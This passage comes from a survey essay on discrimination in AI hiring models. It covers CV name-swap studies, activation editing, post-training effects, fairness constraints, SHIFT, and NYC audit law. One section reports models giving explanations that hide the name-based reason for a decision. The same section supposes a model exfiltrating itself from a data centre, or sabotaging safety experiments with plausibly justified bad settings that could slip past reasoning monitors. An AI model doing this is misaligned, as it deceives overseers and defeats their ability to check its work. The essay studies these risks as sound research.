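The models seemed fair in this simple test. The gap between the interview rates of Black and white versions of the same CVs was below two percentage points in all four openly available models tested. The researchers then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the gap in Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 points to 11, and GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Averaged over the four warnings, the largest gap was 12 points, but it reached 15 for some combinations of model, prompt and warning. Every gap favoured Black over white applicants and women over men.

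Small changes to the prompt had large and unpredictable effects. When the researchers asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini for a sentence or two of reasoning before the decision, the gap with Meta's details disappeared. It came back when they added to the prompt that the company wanted only the top 10% of candidates. Removing the name did not always help. On anonymous CVs, the models favoured members of an alumni network at Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black institutions, over members of the same network at Georgetown or Emory.

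The simple test may have looked fair partly because the four open models chose to interview between 86% and 95% of applicants, and a name cannot make much difference to an applicant whom the model would accept anyway. With company details, Mistral accepted only 40%, so many more CVs were borderline. This would also explain why asking for the top 10% tends to increase the gap. It can't be the whole explanation, because Gemma-2 27B became biased even though it still accepted about 80% of applicants.

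The study covers one occupation, two races and two genders, and its prompts contain very little about the job. A detailed list of requirements might give the models a better basis for their decisions and reduce the influence of the name, but we can't assume it would.

### Explanations that leave out the reason

Employers may not be able to catch this bias by reading the model's reasoning. Karvonen and Marks used keyword searches and a review by GPT-4o to check more than 1,000 written explanations from models whose decisions were clearly biased, and found none that gave race or gender as a reason. They also looked at 63 CVs on which Claude 4 Sonnet, which had been trained to reason at length, changed its decision when the name changed. Its reasoning never mentioned the applicant's race or gender in those cases either.

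In one case, Claude read the CV of an IT specialist with about 20 years' experience, an engineering degree and a military background. When the applicant was named Tamika Williams, Claude wrote that her experience was mostly in government but her core skills were transferable, and recommended an interview. When the applicant was named Todd Baker, Claude wrote that his experience was mostly in government and might not put him in the top tier, and rejected him. A manager who read only one of these explanations would find it reasonable.

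In one example from *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) described to GPT-3.5 a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman who both wanted a job as a nurse. The model preferred the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped only the genders, it preferred the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations often cited the candidates' age and skills but never their gender.

They turned the idea into a general measure. For each fact in a question, they estimate how much changing it alters the model's answers, and how often the model's explanations cite it as a reason. The correlation between the two is the model's faithfulness score, and a perfectly faithful model would score 1. Suppose that changing an applicant's skills has an effect of 0.1, changing her age 0.1 and changing her gender 0.8, while the explanations cite skills 80% of the time, age 60% and gender never.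 The correlation is about −0.97, because the explanations mostly cite the facts that mattered least. The measure is more useful than a pass-or-fail test because it also shows which fact the explanations leave out.

Unfaithful reasoning also occurs on questions unrelated to prejudice. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* asked models separately whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. Models sometimes said yes to both and gave a plausible argument each time. This happened in up to 13% of cases with some commercial models, but in only 0.37% with DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. The newer Claude 4 Sonnet still left out the applicant's race and gender in all 63 hiring cases. A model can therefore be almost always consistent on questions with a checkable answer and still give misleading reasons for a judgement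 about a person.

Alignment researchers care about this because some of them hope to catch a dangerous model by reading its reasoning. Karvonen and Marks caution that the result may not transfer to harder tasks. Choosing yes or no on a CV is easy for a language model, so it can decide without writing out its reasoning and produce a justification afterwards. A harder task may force it to work through the steps in writing. For example, a model trying to copy itself out of a data centre would need a long plan, which it might have to write down to follow. The CV study is strong evidence that employers cannot audit hiring by reading a model's explanations, but much weaker evidence that a monitor would miss such a plan.

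However, some harmful behaviour needs no plan. A model could sabotage a safety experiment by choosing slightly bad settings one at a time and giving a sensible reason for each. Those choices are much more like rejecting Todd Baker than like escaping from a data centre.

### Moving the activations to the midpoint

Since warnings in the prompt did not work reliably, Karvonen and Marks edited the models' activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer computes for every piece of text the model reads. Researchers have found that a concept such as gender often corresponds to a direction in the space of these lists, with activations for women lying further one way along it and activations for men further the other way. The correction finds this direction and removes the difference, working on each layer separately in four steps.

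1. Run the model on invented decisions about people of each group and average the activations, which gives r₊ for white people, say, and r₋ for Black people.
2. Take the difference, and divide each number in it by its usual spread σ, so that naturally variable numbers don't dominate (a tiny constant ε prevents division by zero): d = (r₊ − r₋) / (σ + ε). Then shrink or stretch d to length 1 and call the result u.
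3. Find the midpoint between the two groups along u: b = ½ (r₊·u + r₋·u), where r·u is how far r lies along u.
4. While the model reads a real CV, move each activation v to the midpoint: v′ = v − (v·u − b) u.

To correct for race and gender together, the last step subtracts one such term for each.

Suppose each activation had only two numbers, each with a spread of 1, and the averages were r₊ = (5, 5) and r₋ = (2, 1). The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so u = (0.6, 0.8). The averages lie at 7 and 2 along u, so their midpoint is 4.5. The model reads the same CV under two names. With a white-sounding name, the activation is (6.5, 4.5), which lies at 7.5 along u, 3 above the midpoint. With a Black-sounding name, it is (3.5, 0.5), which lies at 2.5, 2 below the midpoint.

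(6.5, 4.5) − 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.7, 2.1)

(3.5, 0.5) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.7, 2.1)

The two versions are now identical, so nothing later in the model can treat them differently. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, though, and two names can differ in more ways than one direction captures, so some bias can remain.

Karvonen and Marks shifted activations to the midpoint because setting them to zero along u badly damaged the Gemma-3 models. Zeroing may have given the rest of the model activations unlike those it received in training. In the example, zero lies below both groups, which are at 2 and 7, while the midpoint, 4.5, lies between them.

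The correction reduced the gaps in interview rates to under 2.5 percentage points in every case and under one point in most. It also worked when the alumni network was the only clue to the applicant's race, even though the researchers had found the direction using invented decisions on which the models showed hardly any bias. The table shows how much the correction lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on many subjects, and how it changed the number of applicants the models accepted when the prompt included company details.

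| Model | Exam score before | Exam score after | Applicants accepted before | Applicants accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

The loss of ability was negligible in two models and noticeable in the smallest one. The changes in acceptance rates are more worrying. Karvonen and Marks attribute them mainly to the removal of bias, but that can't explain all of the 13.5-point increase for Gemma-3 12B in the last row. If a model accepts Black applicants 12 points more often than white ones, raising white applicants to the same rate increases the average by only 6 points, and closing the gender gap would add a few more. The edit probably also made the model more lenient towards everybody. An employer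 would have to check for side effects like this before relying on the method.

### The same models before and after

The hiring results so far cannot show whether post-training caused the preference for Black and female applicants, because every model Karvonen and Marks tested had already been post-trained. In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) compared ten models with their versions from before post-training. They generated candidate profiles from US labour statistics for 177 occupations and explicitly stated each candidate's race, gender and disability. The table shows how often the models chose candidates from one group relative to otherwise identical candidates from another, calculated from the changes the paper reports.

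| Candidates compared | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Women relative to men | 3% more often | 13% more often |
| Black relative to white candidates | 2% more often | 10% more often |
| Disabled relative to non-disabled candidates | 3% less often | 8% less often |

Post-training increased all three differences, but it also made the models' choices depend much more on qualifications. Before post-training, a candidate's profile explained almost none of the models' choices, and a model that chooses almost at random cannot discriminate much. Post-training multiplied the weight on qualifications by between 3.4 and 4.5, the weight on being female by 5.0, on being Black by 5.1 and on being disabled by 2.5. Relative to a year of education, being female or Black therefore counted somewhat more than before, and being disabled counted less. Part of what looks like new discrimination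 is a general increase in how strongly the models respond to anything in the profile, though disabled applicants' chances relative to other candidates still got worse.

These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that models mirror society. In experiments with human employers, equally qualified Black candidates received 32% fewer positive responses than white candidates, whereas post-trained models favoured Black candidates by 9%. Women had a 4% advantage with human employers and a 13% advantage with the models. Disabled candidates were at a disadvantage with both, by 41% with human employers and 6% with the models.

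Wang and colleagues looked for a cause in the post-training data of Olmo 3, a model family whose developers publish everything they train on. Among 110,295 examples meant to teach the model safe behaviour, similar shares mentioned gender (5.8%), race (5.1%) and disability (4.6%). But examples that argued for a group's equality were 34% rarer for disability than for gender and 40% rarer than for race. The researchers then measured how post-training changed each group's effect on the hiring decision inside the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. In its final layer, the change favoured women and Black candidates and counted against disabled ones. The data fit the behaviour well, but showing that one caused the other would require adding the missing examples and training the model again.

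Post-training can also introduce bias against a group that developers seem to have overlooked. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) tested ten pairs of models on CVs for 76 occupations, varying the graduation date to signal the applicant's age. After post-training, the models were 3.6% less likely to call back applicants over 45, and eight of the ten pairs shifted against them. Olmo 3's developers publish versions from the middle of post-training, so the researchers could trace the change to the stage where the model learns from examples of good answers. That stage also did the most to improve the model's choice of qualified applicants.

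Post-training also made different companies' models agree more. Suppose ten employers each reject half of their applicants. If they decided independently, all ten would reject only about one applicant in a thousand, but if they used models with exactly the same preferences, all ten would reject the same half. In the experiment, the share of applicants whom the models consistently rejected rose from 5.6% before post-training to 17.3% after it. It ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across groups, and Bone and colleagues attribute most of that inequality to age. Much of the agreement probably comes from the models identifying the same good applicants, but an older applicant whom one model marks down for her age is still more likely to face the same bias at the next company.

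### Overcorrection or imitation

The obvious explanation for the preference for Black and female applicants is that developers expected their models to have absorbed prejudice against these groups and overcorrected in training. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) suggests this as one hypothesis. It tested six models for biases that their reasoning does not mention, and found that all 22 gender biases it detected favoured women and all 21 biases of race or ethnicity favoured minorities. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 14 models on race. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured white applicants by 2.1 percentage points, while most later models had the opposite preference or none. GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model from 2023 in the test, so the evidence for a change between generations depends heavily on one model.

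Overcorrection counts against the mirror view, because the bias would come from the developers' training rather than from data about society. But "overcorrection" doesn't quite describe the results of Wang and colleagues, because their ten models hardly favoured any race before post-training, so there was little racial bias to correct.

The main alternative explanation is imitation. Even after post-training, a language model may still be continuing its prompt in a plausible way. If the prompt describes a screener at Meta, the model may choose the answer such a screener would be likely to give. If its training data included many articles about technology companies trying to hire more women and Black engineers, it could favour those applicants because the articles make that choice seem likely. This would explain why the bias appeared only after the researchers named a company. It is also compatible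 with the mirror view, but the model would be reflecting what people write about employers rather than how employers behave, since field experiments suggest that real employers favour white applicants.

Karvonen and Marks tried to test one version of this idea by deleting the passages about diversity from Meta's description, and the gaps stayed about the same. The bias also went in the same direction for General Motors and for a Palantir job in Texas. Neither result rules out imitation, since a model may have learned about a company's reputation elsewhere. A better test would use an employer known for the opposite preference. If the model then favoured white men, it would be imitating. The effect of the top-10% instruction is harder to explain as imitation, because the instruction increased the bias even though it describes a standard, not an employer.

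Testing the same model before and after post-training, with and without a named employer, would decide between the two explanations. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

| Version of the model | Employer in the prompt | If post-training overcorrects | If the model imitates employers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | None | Little bias | Little bias |
| Before post-training | Named | Little bias | Favours Black and female applicants |
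| After post-training | None | Favours Black and female applicants | Little bias |
| After post-training | Named | Favours Black and female applicants | Favours Black and female applicants |

Each existing study covers only part of this table. Using generated profiles, Wang and colleagues found little bias before post-training and a clear bias after it, which is evidence for overcorrection. However, they stated the candidates' race outright, which may provoke a stronger reaction than a name that implies it. Karvonen and Marks found little bias after post-training when they named no employer, which is evidence for imitation. But their prompts also warned against discrimination, and the models accepted nearly everyone, either of which could have hidden a bias.

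That difference may also explain why Hofmann and colleagues found prejudice against Black people while the hiring studies found a preference for them. When a prompt states a person's race or signals it clearly with a name, the model may recognize the kind of case it was trained on. Dialect is a less clear signal of race. The same model could therefore favour an applicant listed as Black and mark her down for her dialect. Researchers would need to put both signals into the same CVs to test this, because Hofmann and colleagues used older models than most of the hiring studies did.

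Comparing a model before and after post-training is also difficult because a model that has not gone through post-training often doesn't answer the question, so a gap of zero may only mean that its answers were random. Researchers could measure the probabilities it assigns to "yes" and "no", and first check that these favor a good CV over a bad one. Outside researchers can do this only when the developer releases both versions, so OpenAI and Anthropic would have to run the test themselves for GPT-4o and Claude.

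## The methods that follow from each diagnosis

The right remedy for a hiring model that unfairly favours some applicants depends on the cause. Researchers may take years to agree on that cause, but an employer using the model has to decide what to do now. If the model was given the wrong goal, the employer should change what it predicts. If it learned the wrong rule, someone has to find and remove that rule. If the data are unequal, the employer needs different data. If the institution is badly run, it may need to change how it uses the model or stop using it.

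### Correcting the goal

The most direct remedy is a better target, like the one that removed most of the disparity in the hospital algorithm. Often no better target is available, so engineers keep the old one and constrain the model's decisions. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) shows how to equalize error rates across groups without retraining the model. For a model that only accepts or rejects people, the method has four steps.

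1. From past records, calculate two rates for each group: the share of good applicants the model accepts and the share of poor applicants it accepts.
2. Work out which other pairs of rates each group could have if the employer overruled some of the model's decisions at random.
3. Among the pairs that every group can reach, choose the one whose mistakes cost least.
4. Overrule decisions in each group at the rates that produce this pair.

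If the employer keeps a share k of the model's acceptances and reverses a share r of its rejections, each rate changes as follows:

new rate = k × old rate + r × (1 − old rate)

Suppose groups A and B each contain 400 good applicants and 400 poor ones. In group A the model accepts 90% of the good applicants and 10% of the poor ones. It knows less about group B, where it accepts 70% and 30%. Random overruling cannot improve the model's decisions about group B, but it can make the decisions about group A worse until they match. With k = 0.75 and r = 0.25, group A's rates become

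0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7 for good applicants

0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.3 for poor applicants

The table also shows a weaker version, which Hardt and colleagues call equal opportunity. It equalizes only the acceptance rate for good applicants.

| | Good applicants accepted, A | Poor applicants accepted, A | Good applicants accepted, B | Poor applicants accepted, B | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
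| Original model | 360 | 40 | 280 | 120 | 80% |
| Equal error rates | 280 | 120 | 280 | 120 | 70% |
| Equal opportunity | 280 | 31 | 280 | 120 | 76% |

Equalizing error rates lowers accuracy by ten points here and leaves nobody in group B better off. Employers can usually do better, because most models produce a score and an employer can set a separate cut-off for each group. Equal opportunity then requires no random decisions, but equal error rates usually still do. To equalize error rates, the employer sets two cut-offs per group, accepts everybody above the higher one, and draws lots for people between the two.

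Hardt and colleagues tested these rules on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, divided into four racial groups. They imagined a lender that makes money on a set of borrowers if at least 82% of them avoid default. They measured each rule's cost as the profit lost compared with setting each group's cut-off purely to maximize profit.

| Lending rule | Share of the maximum profit |
|---|---|
| One cut-off for everyone | 99.3% |
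| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equal error rates | 80.2% |
| Equal selection rates | 69.8% |

The single cut-off cost the lender little, but it left Black people who would have repaid much less likely to get a loan than white people who would have repaid. Hardt and colleagues argue that their rules rightly put the losses from bad predictions on the lender, which gives it a reason to collect better information about a small group for which it predicts poorly. But some applicants also lose out. In the hiring example, 80 fewer good applicants from group A get the job, and in the credit data, equal error rates made loans slightly harder to get for creditworthy people of every race.

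The method assumes that the recorded outcomes are right. If the hospital had applied it to predictions of cost, it would have equalized errors in predicting patients' bills. Employers have no outcome records for the people they rejected. To use the method, they would also have to know each applicant's group and treat the groups differently, but the US Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to use different cut-off scores by race or sex on employment tests. Hardt and colleagues recommend their adjustment only when better data are no longer an option, and do not regard passing their test as proof of fairness.

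### Finding and removing the wrong rule

Worst-group training can break a model's reliance on a shortcut if the training data contain some cases where the shortcut fails. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) tried to do this without such cases. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, but all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, so it could get every training example right by learning either profession or gender.

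They then tested it on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. It identified the profession correctly only 61.9% of the time, but its answers matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time, so it had mostly learned to detect gender.

Their remedy, called SHIFT, relies on a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of simpler parts:

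activation = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + error

Each v is a direction that represents one feature of the text, such as words associated with women. Each f measures how strongly that feature is present, and b is a constant. Only a few features are active for any piece of text, which makes it easier to see what each one responds to. SHIFT has four steps.

1. Measure how much each feature contributes to the classifier's accuracy on its training data. If the classifier gives the right profession a probability of 0.8, and 0.5 once a feature is switched off, the feature's effect is ln 0.8 − ln 0.5 = 0.47. Marks and colleagues estimate these effects for all features together, because switching off each one in turn would take too long.
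2. Have a person read the passages that activate each important feature most strongly and judge whether the feature is relevant to the task.
3. Switch off the irrelevant ones.
4. If necessary, train the classifier a little more on the same data.

The first step found 67 important features, and the researchers judged 55 of them irrelevant. The table shows the results on the balanced biographies. A classifier that ignored gender would score about 50% in the third column.

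| Classifier | Right about profession | Answers that match gender | Right about profession, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After SHIFT and further training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced biographies | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The further training used the same male professors and female nurses, yet the classifier did not go back to using gender. The researchers' judgement also compared well with a method that had the unfair advantage of using the balanced biographies to pick the 55 features that contributed most to guessing gender. That method had the same overall accuracy, 88.5%, but its accuracy on the worst group was only 62.9%. Switching off 55 of the model's individual units instead of features raised overall accuracy only to 75.5%.

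Marks and colleagues used biographies to study a larger problem. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings. When raters can check an answer, they usually approve the right one, so a model gets the same reward for being right as for pleasing the rater. On questions too hard for raters to check, the answer that pleases them may be wrong, and nobody can supply examples labelled with the right answer. The biographies used for training likewise contained nothing to separate profession from gender. An overseer might look inside the model for features that track the rater's approval and remove them. Biographies are a good test of this method because researchers can use the balanced set to check whether the removal worked.

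SHIFT also differs from the activation editing that Karvonen and Samuel Marks later used on hiring models. That method corrects for a characteristic the engineer has chosen in advance, such as race, whereas SHIFT can reveal a shortcut that nobody suspected.

But SHIFT depends on a person recognizing the shortcut. Words associated with women are obviously irrelevant to whether somebody is a nurse. A hiring model's feature for career breaks would be harder to judge, because a break could mean motherhood or out-of-date skills. A feature that tracks raters' approval may be harder still to identify. The autoencoders also failed to capture between 1% and 15% of the variation in the model's activations, and the reviewer would not see a shortcut in that remainder. The language model behind the classifier, Pythia-70M, is much smaller than any commercial chatbot, and the experiment covered only one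 pair of professions.

### Changing the data

The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes several ways to correct a language model's training data. Developers can balance the data by adding examples of underrepresented groups, or filter out low-quality text. They can also use counterfactual data augmentation, which means copying a sentence and changing the words that indicate the group. For example, if the data contains "the engineer finished his shift", they would add "the engineer finished her shift".

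Balancing can work well. In Marks and colleagues' experiment, a classifier trained on balanced biographies slightly outperformed SHIFT on the worst group, and nobody had to inspect a feature. Filtering can help too, as it did for the small language model that Hu and colleagues trained on partisan posts. However, both remedies require developers to know what to add or delete. Marks and colleagues could balance the biographies only because they knew that gender was the problem and had biographies of male nurses to add.

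*Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (2026) notes that swapping words reduces bias but often makes a model worse at ordinary language. One likely reason is that a simple swap can produce nonsense, such as a man who is seven months pregnant. The paper proposes having a large language model write new context for the swapped sentences, then discarding the ambiguous or irrelevant results. Gender is the easiest kind of bias to treat this way because English has matching pairs such as "he" and "she". To cover other kinds, *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) used sentences that contradict a stereotype instead of swapping words.

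The same technique works on biases unrelated to social groups. A reward model learns to predict people's ratings, and developers use it to train chatbots. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that reward models had learned to favour features such as jargon and vagueness, which often appeared in the answers people preferred. The researchers took answers that people had rejected, added the unwanted feature, and trained the reward models to rank the result below the preferred answer. This substantially reduced the models' reliance on all five features they tested.

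The researchers knew they wanted to remove vagueness, which nobody would defend, but it is not always clear whether to remove a difference between groups. If a disease is nine times as common in women, a medical model trained on equal numbers of male and female patients will underestimate women's risk, while a model trained on the real proportions may miss the disease in men. Developers have to decide which mistake is worse, and they can't determine that from the medical records.

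Hardt and colleagues proved a more general version of this point with two imaginary credit scores. The first adds together an applicant's financial record and something that indicates their race, such as the language they speak at home. The second uses only the applicant's wealth, which differs between racial groups. Most people would consider the first score racial profiling and be less troubled by the second. But they chose the numbers so that race, score and repayment have exactly the same statistical relationship in both cases, which means no test based only on those three variables can distinguish the two scores.

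Seeing the inputs would not help much either, because wealth in this example could equal the sum of the other two numbers for every applicant. A statistician would have to know what the numbers mean and how each affects repayment before deciding which differences should remain. Cleaner data would make the numbers more accurate but would not supply that knowledge.

### Auditing the institution

A researcher who suspects the institution is at fault starts by mapping its decisions. Osoba and colleagues recommend tracing the whole chain, which in criminal justice runs from the police patrol to the parole board, to find the step that caused a bad result. They also note that researchers who look only at the algorithm tend to answer every failure with a better algorithm. An institution can instead supervise an imperfect tool closely and compensate the people the tool harms.

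The main methods are impact assessments, audits, appeals and refusal. An impact assessment is written before a system goes into use and describes whom it will affect, how it could harm them and who would be responsible for remedying the harm. An outside audit checks what the system does in practice. A right of appeal lets affected people contest a decision, and refusal means the institution does not use the system. We know most about audits, because New York City has required them for hiring software since July 2023.

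Under New York City's Local Law 144, an employer that uses automated hiring software must have an independent auditor test it every year for race and sex bias, publish a summary, and tell applicants about the tool. Auditors report an impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the ratio for women is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8, which just meets the EEOC's 80% guideline. The law doesn't require any particular result, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool, although it may be sued under other laws.

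Few employers published anything at first. For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, as if looking for jobs. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because it covers a tool only if the tool replaces human judgement or substantially assists it, for example by counting for more than any other factor. Each employer decides whether its own tool meets that test, and two employers can use the same software and have different legal duties. Of 26 employers that replied to a follow-up survey, 23 said that the law did not apply to them.

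The published results looked good, with only nine of the 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But employers with bad results have a reason not to publish them, since a rejected applicant could use the figures in court. Wright and colleagues cite interviews in which auditors said some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues later collected all 116 audits they could find for *Auditing the Audits* (2025), and the results were less reassuring. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. Some audits could hardly have detected discrimination; one auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. Employers may also pool their data with other customers of the same vendor, so the audit on a company's website can contain little or no information about its own applicants.

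In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing. Suppose that 50 more people applied for the job in the example above without stating their sex. If all of them were women, the selection rate for women could be anywhere between

40 / 150 = 27% and (40 + 50) / 150 = 60%

and the impact ratio between 0.53 and 1.2. Gerchick and colleagues made this calculation for the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could really be below 0.8. That is an extreme assumption. If the unidentified applicants have the same mix of groups as the others, the figure falls to 28%.

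The legal measure can also miss discrimination even when the data are complete. For tools that score applicants, auditors report the share of each group that scores above the median. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women do, the impact ratio is 1, but the employer might interview only the top 20 applicants, and 16 of those could be men. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules also leave open whether an audit should cover the tool alone or the whole hiring process. An audit of the tool alone would fall into what Selbst and colleagues call the framing trap.

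Enforcement has been weak. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarizes the New York State Comptroller's findings about the city department responsible for the law. The department had reviewed 32 published audits and identified one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. When the staff called the city's hotline about hiring software, 75% of their calls never reached the department. The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

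The European Union regulates both the developers and users of hiring software. Its AI Act treats such software as high-risk and requires developers to manage risks, examine their training data for bias and make human oversight possible. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for hiring tools and similar systems, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Until then, we can't learn from the European rules whether regulating developers works better than New York's approach.

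The value of a right to appeal or refuse depends on what replaces the tool. New York City employers must tell applicants that they can ask for another process, but Wright and colleagues note that employers need not provide one unless another law requires it. One employer in their survey said it used hiring tools elsewhere but not for jobs in the city. This protects its New York applicants from a biased algorithm, but no law makes employers publish how fairly their human recruiters choose. The recruiters in Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment favoured white-sounding names without using any software.

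### Four remedies for one hiring system

| Diagnosis | Method | Best evidence | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong goal | Change the target or equalize error rates | A new target cut the excess illness among Black patients in the hospital case by 84% | The new target is also a proxy, and equal error rates rely on accurate outcome records |
| Wrong rule | Find the rule inside the model and remove it | SHIFT raised accuracy on the worst group from 24.4% to 76.0% | A person must recognize the shortcut, and the test used one very small model |
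| Unequal data | Balance, augment or filter the data | Balanced biographies raised accuracy on the worst group to 91.9% | The data do not show which differences are justified |
| Deployment | Impact assessments, audits, appeals or refusal | New York's audits exposed impact ratios below 0.8 for many tools | Employers decide whether the law applies, and nobody has shown that discrimination fell |

A hypothetical supermarket chain uses software to rank applicants for deputy manager. The software, trained on ten years of records to predict who will stay for two years, ranks women lower than men with similar experience. Each diagnosis seems to fit. Staying for two years is only a proxy for managing well, the model might be relying on mentions of a parent-teacher association, few past managers were women, and regional directors interview only the top 20 applicants.

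The chain should first examine what the software is trained to predict, because the other technical remedies depend on it. Equalizing error rates now would equalize mistakes about who stays, and the chain still wouldn't know who manages well. A reviewer using SHIFT would find the parent-teacher feature and see that it does help predict who leaves. If women in these jobs have left more often than men, adding more of their records would reinforce that pattern in the software.

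The chain could instead train the software to predict managers' appraisals after their first year, if it also checked those appraisals for prejudice. The reviewer could then reasonably remove the parent-teacher feature, and extra records of successful women would help. An auditor should compare the groups among the top 20, because the directors never look further down the list.

The chain would also need to find out why women were leaving. If stores schedule deputy managers for late shifts and refuse to let them swap, some of the women the corrected software recommends will leave too. Changing the shifts might keep them, without any change to the model.

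## Cooperation between fairness and alignment researchers

The supermarket chain would need several kinds of expertise to fix its hiring. Alignment researchers have done much to develop the methods for reading a model's features, while fairness researchers know more about auditing a shortlist or finding out why women leave. One employer can hire both kinds of expert, but it is harder to say whether the two communities should pool their research. The answer depends partly on why AI systems discriminate.

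If discrimination usually comes from a wrong goal or a wrong lesson from training, fairness and alignment researchers are studying the same failures and can share test cases. The hospital algorithm, for example, gives alignment researchers a real system whose proxy and purpose can be measured separately. If discrimination comes mainly from unequal data or careless institutions, they have less to share. A method for stopping a model from deceiving its operators would not have helped the Dutch parents who had to repay a year's benefit over a missing signature. The two communities might still want some of the same laws, but they would also compete for money and attention.

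### How far apart the communities are

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured how often AI safety and AI ethics researchers write papers together. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences, including FAccT, held between 2020 and 2025. They kept papers that contained at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords and that a language model judged relevant, leaving 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. Their "ethics" category is close to fairness research, but their "safety" category is broader than alignment research because it includes topics such as robustness.

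Only 609 of the papers, or 9.5%, contained both safety and ethics keywords. Another 2,874 contained safety keywords alone, and 2,959 contained ethics keywords alone. Among the 4,564 authors who had written at least two of the papers, 83.1% of co-authorship links were between members of the same community.

To judge that figure, we need to know how many links would stay inside by chance. The percentages that Roytburg and Miller report for each community imply that out of every 100 links, about 47 join two safety authors, 36 join two ethics authors and 17 cross over. Safety authors therefore account for about 55% of the ends of all links. If people chose their co-authors regardless of field, the share of links that stayed inside would be

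0.55² + 0.45² ≈ 0.51

The 83% figure is well above chance, but it overstates the separation in two ways. First, Roytburg and Miller describe these links as joining authors who work exclusively on one subject, yet 51% of the authors in the network had used both kinds of keyword. The calculation must have put these mixed authors on one side or the other. Second, the method partly produces the separation it measures, because a joint paper counts towards the label of everyone who wrote it. If a safety researcher and a fairness researcher write a paper together about tricking chatbots into breaking their rules, the fairness researcher will look more like a safety author, and their link may then count as one inside safety.

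Roytburg and Miller also conclude that the connection between the communities is fragile because it depends on a few people. They looked at the shortest chains of co-authors between members of the two communities, then repeated the measurement after randomly shuffling the community labels among the authors.

| | Real labels | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Chains that pass through the best-connected 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% |
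| Chains that pass through the best-connected 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% |
| Pairs from different communities within five links of each other | 16.9% | 21.5% |

The best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people, are nearly as dominant when the labels are meaningless. They connect the whole network, so their role in linking safety and ethics is hardly special. The last row is better evidence of a gap because it shows that people in different communities are harder to reach than chance would predict. None of these results measure who reads whom, and a fairness researcher may know the alignment literature well without ever writing a paper with an alignment researcher.

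In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers to find out what safety researchers work on. The most common topic was noise and outliers, meaning models that fail on corrupted or unusual inputs. Arguments about superintelligent machines fell into the smallest of the eight categories, undesirable behaviour. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh see AI safety as a continuation of safety engineering in fields such as aviation, and worry that equating it with extinction risk drives away researchers who do not share that concern.

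Their review shows that the safety literature is broad, but not that it includes discrimination. They searched for papers on AI with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align" in the title, abstract or keywords, and discarded those about a single narrow application. An audit of hiring software would probably have failed both tests. They also stopped searching in November 2023 and left out the online forums where alignment researchers discuss much of their work, so they probably undercounted papers about extinction. The largest category is still relevant to fairness, since a model that fails on unusual inputs may also fail on a rare group of people.

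### Arguments for working together

Separating fairness research from alignment research makes little sense to researchers who, like Gabriel and Ghazavi, treat unfair algorithms and uncontrollable ones as parts of one challenge. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) goes further and argues that AI safety includes every effort to prevent or reduce harm from AI. On that view, a funder should not rank a project on bias below one on superintelligence merely because of its subject.

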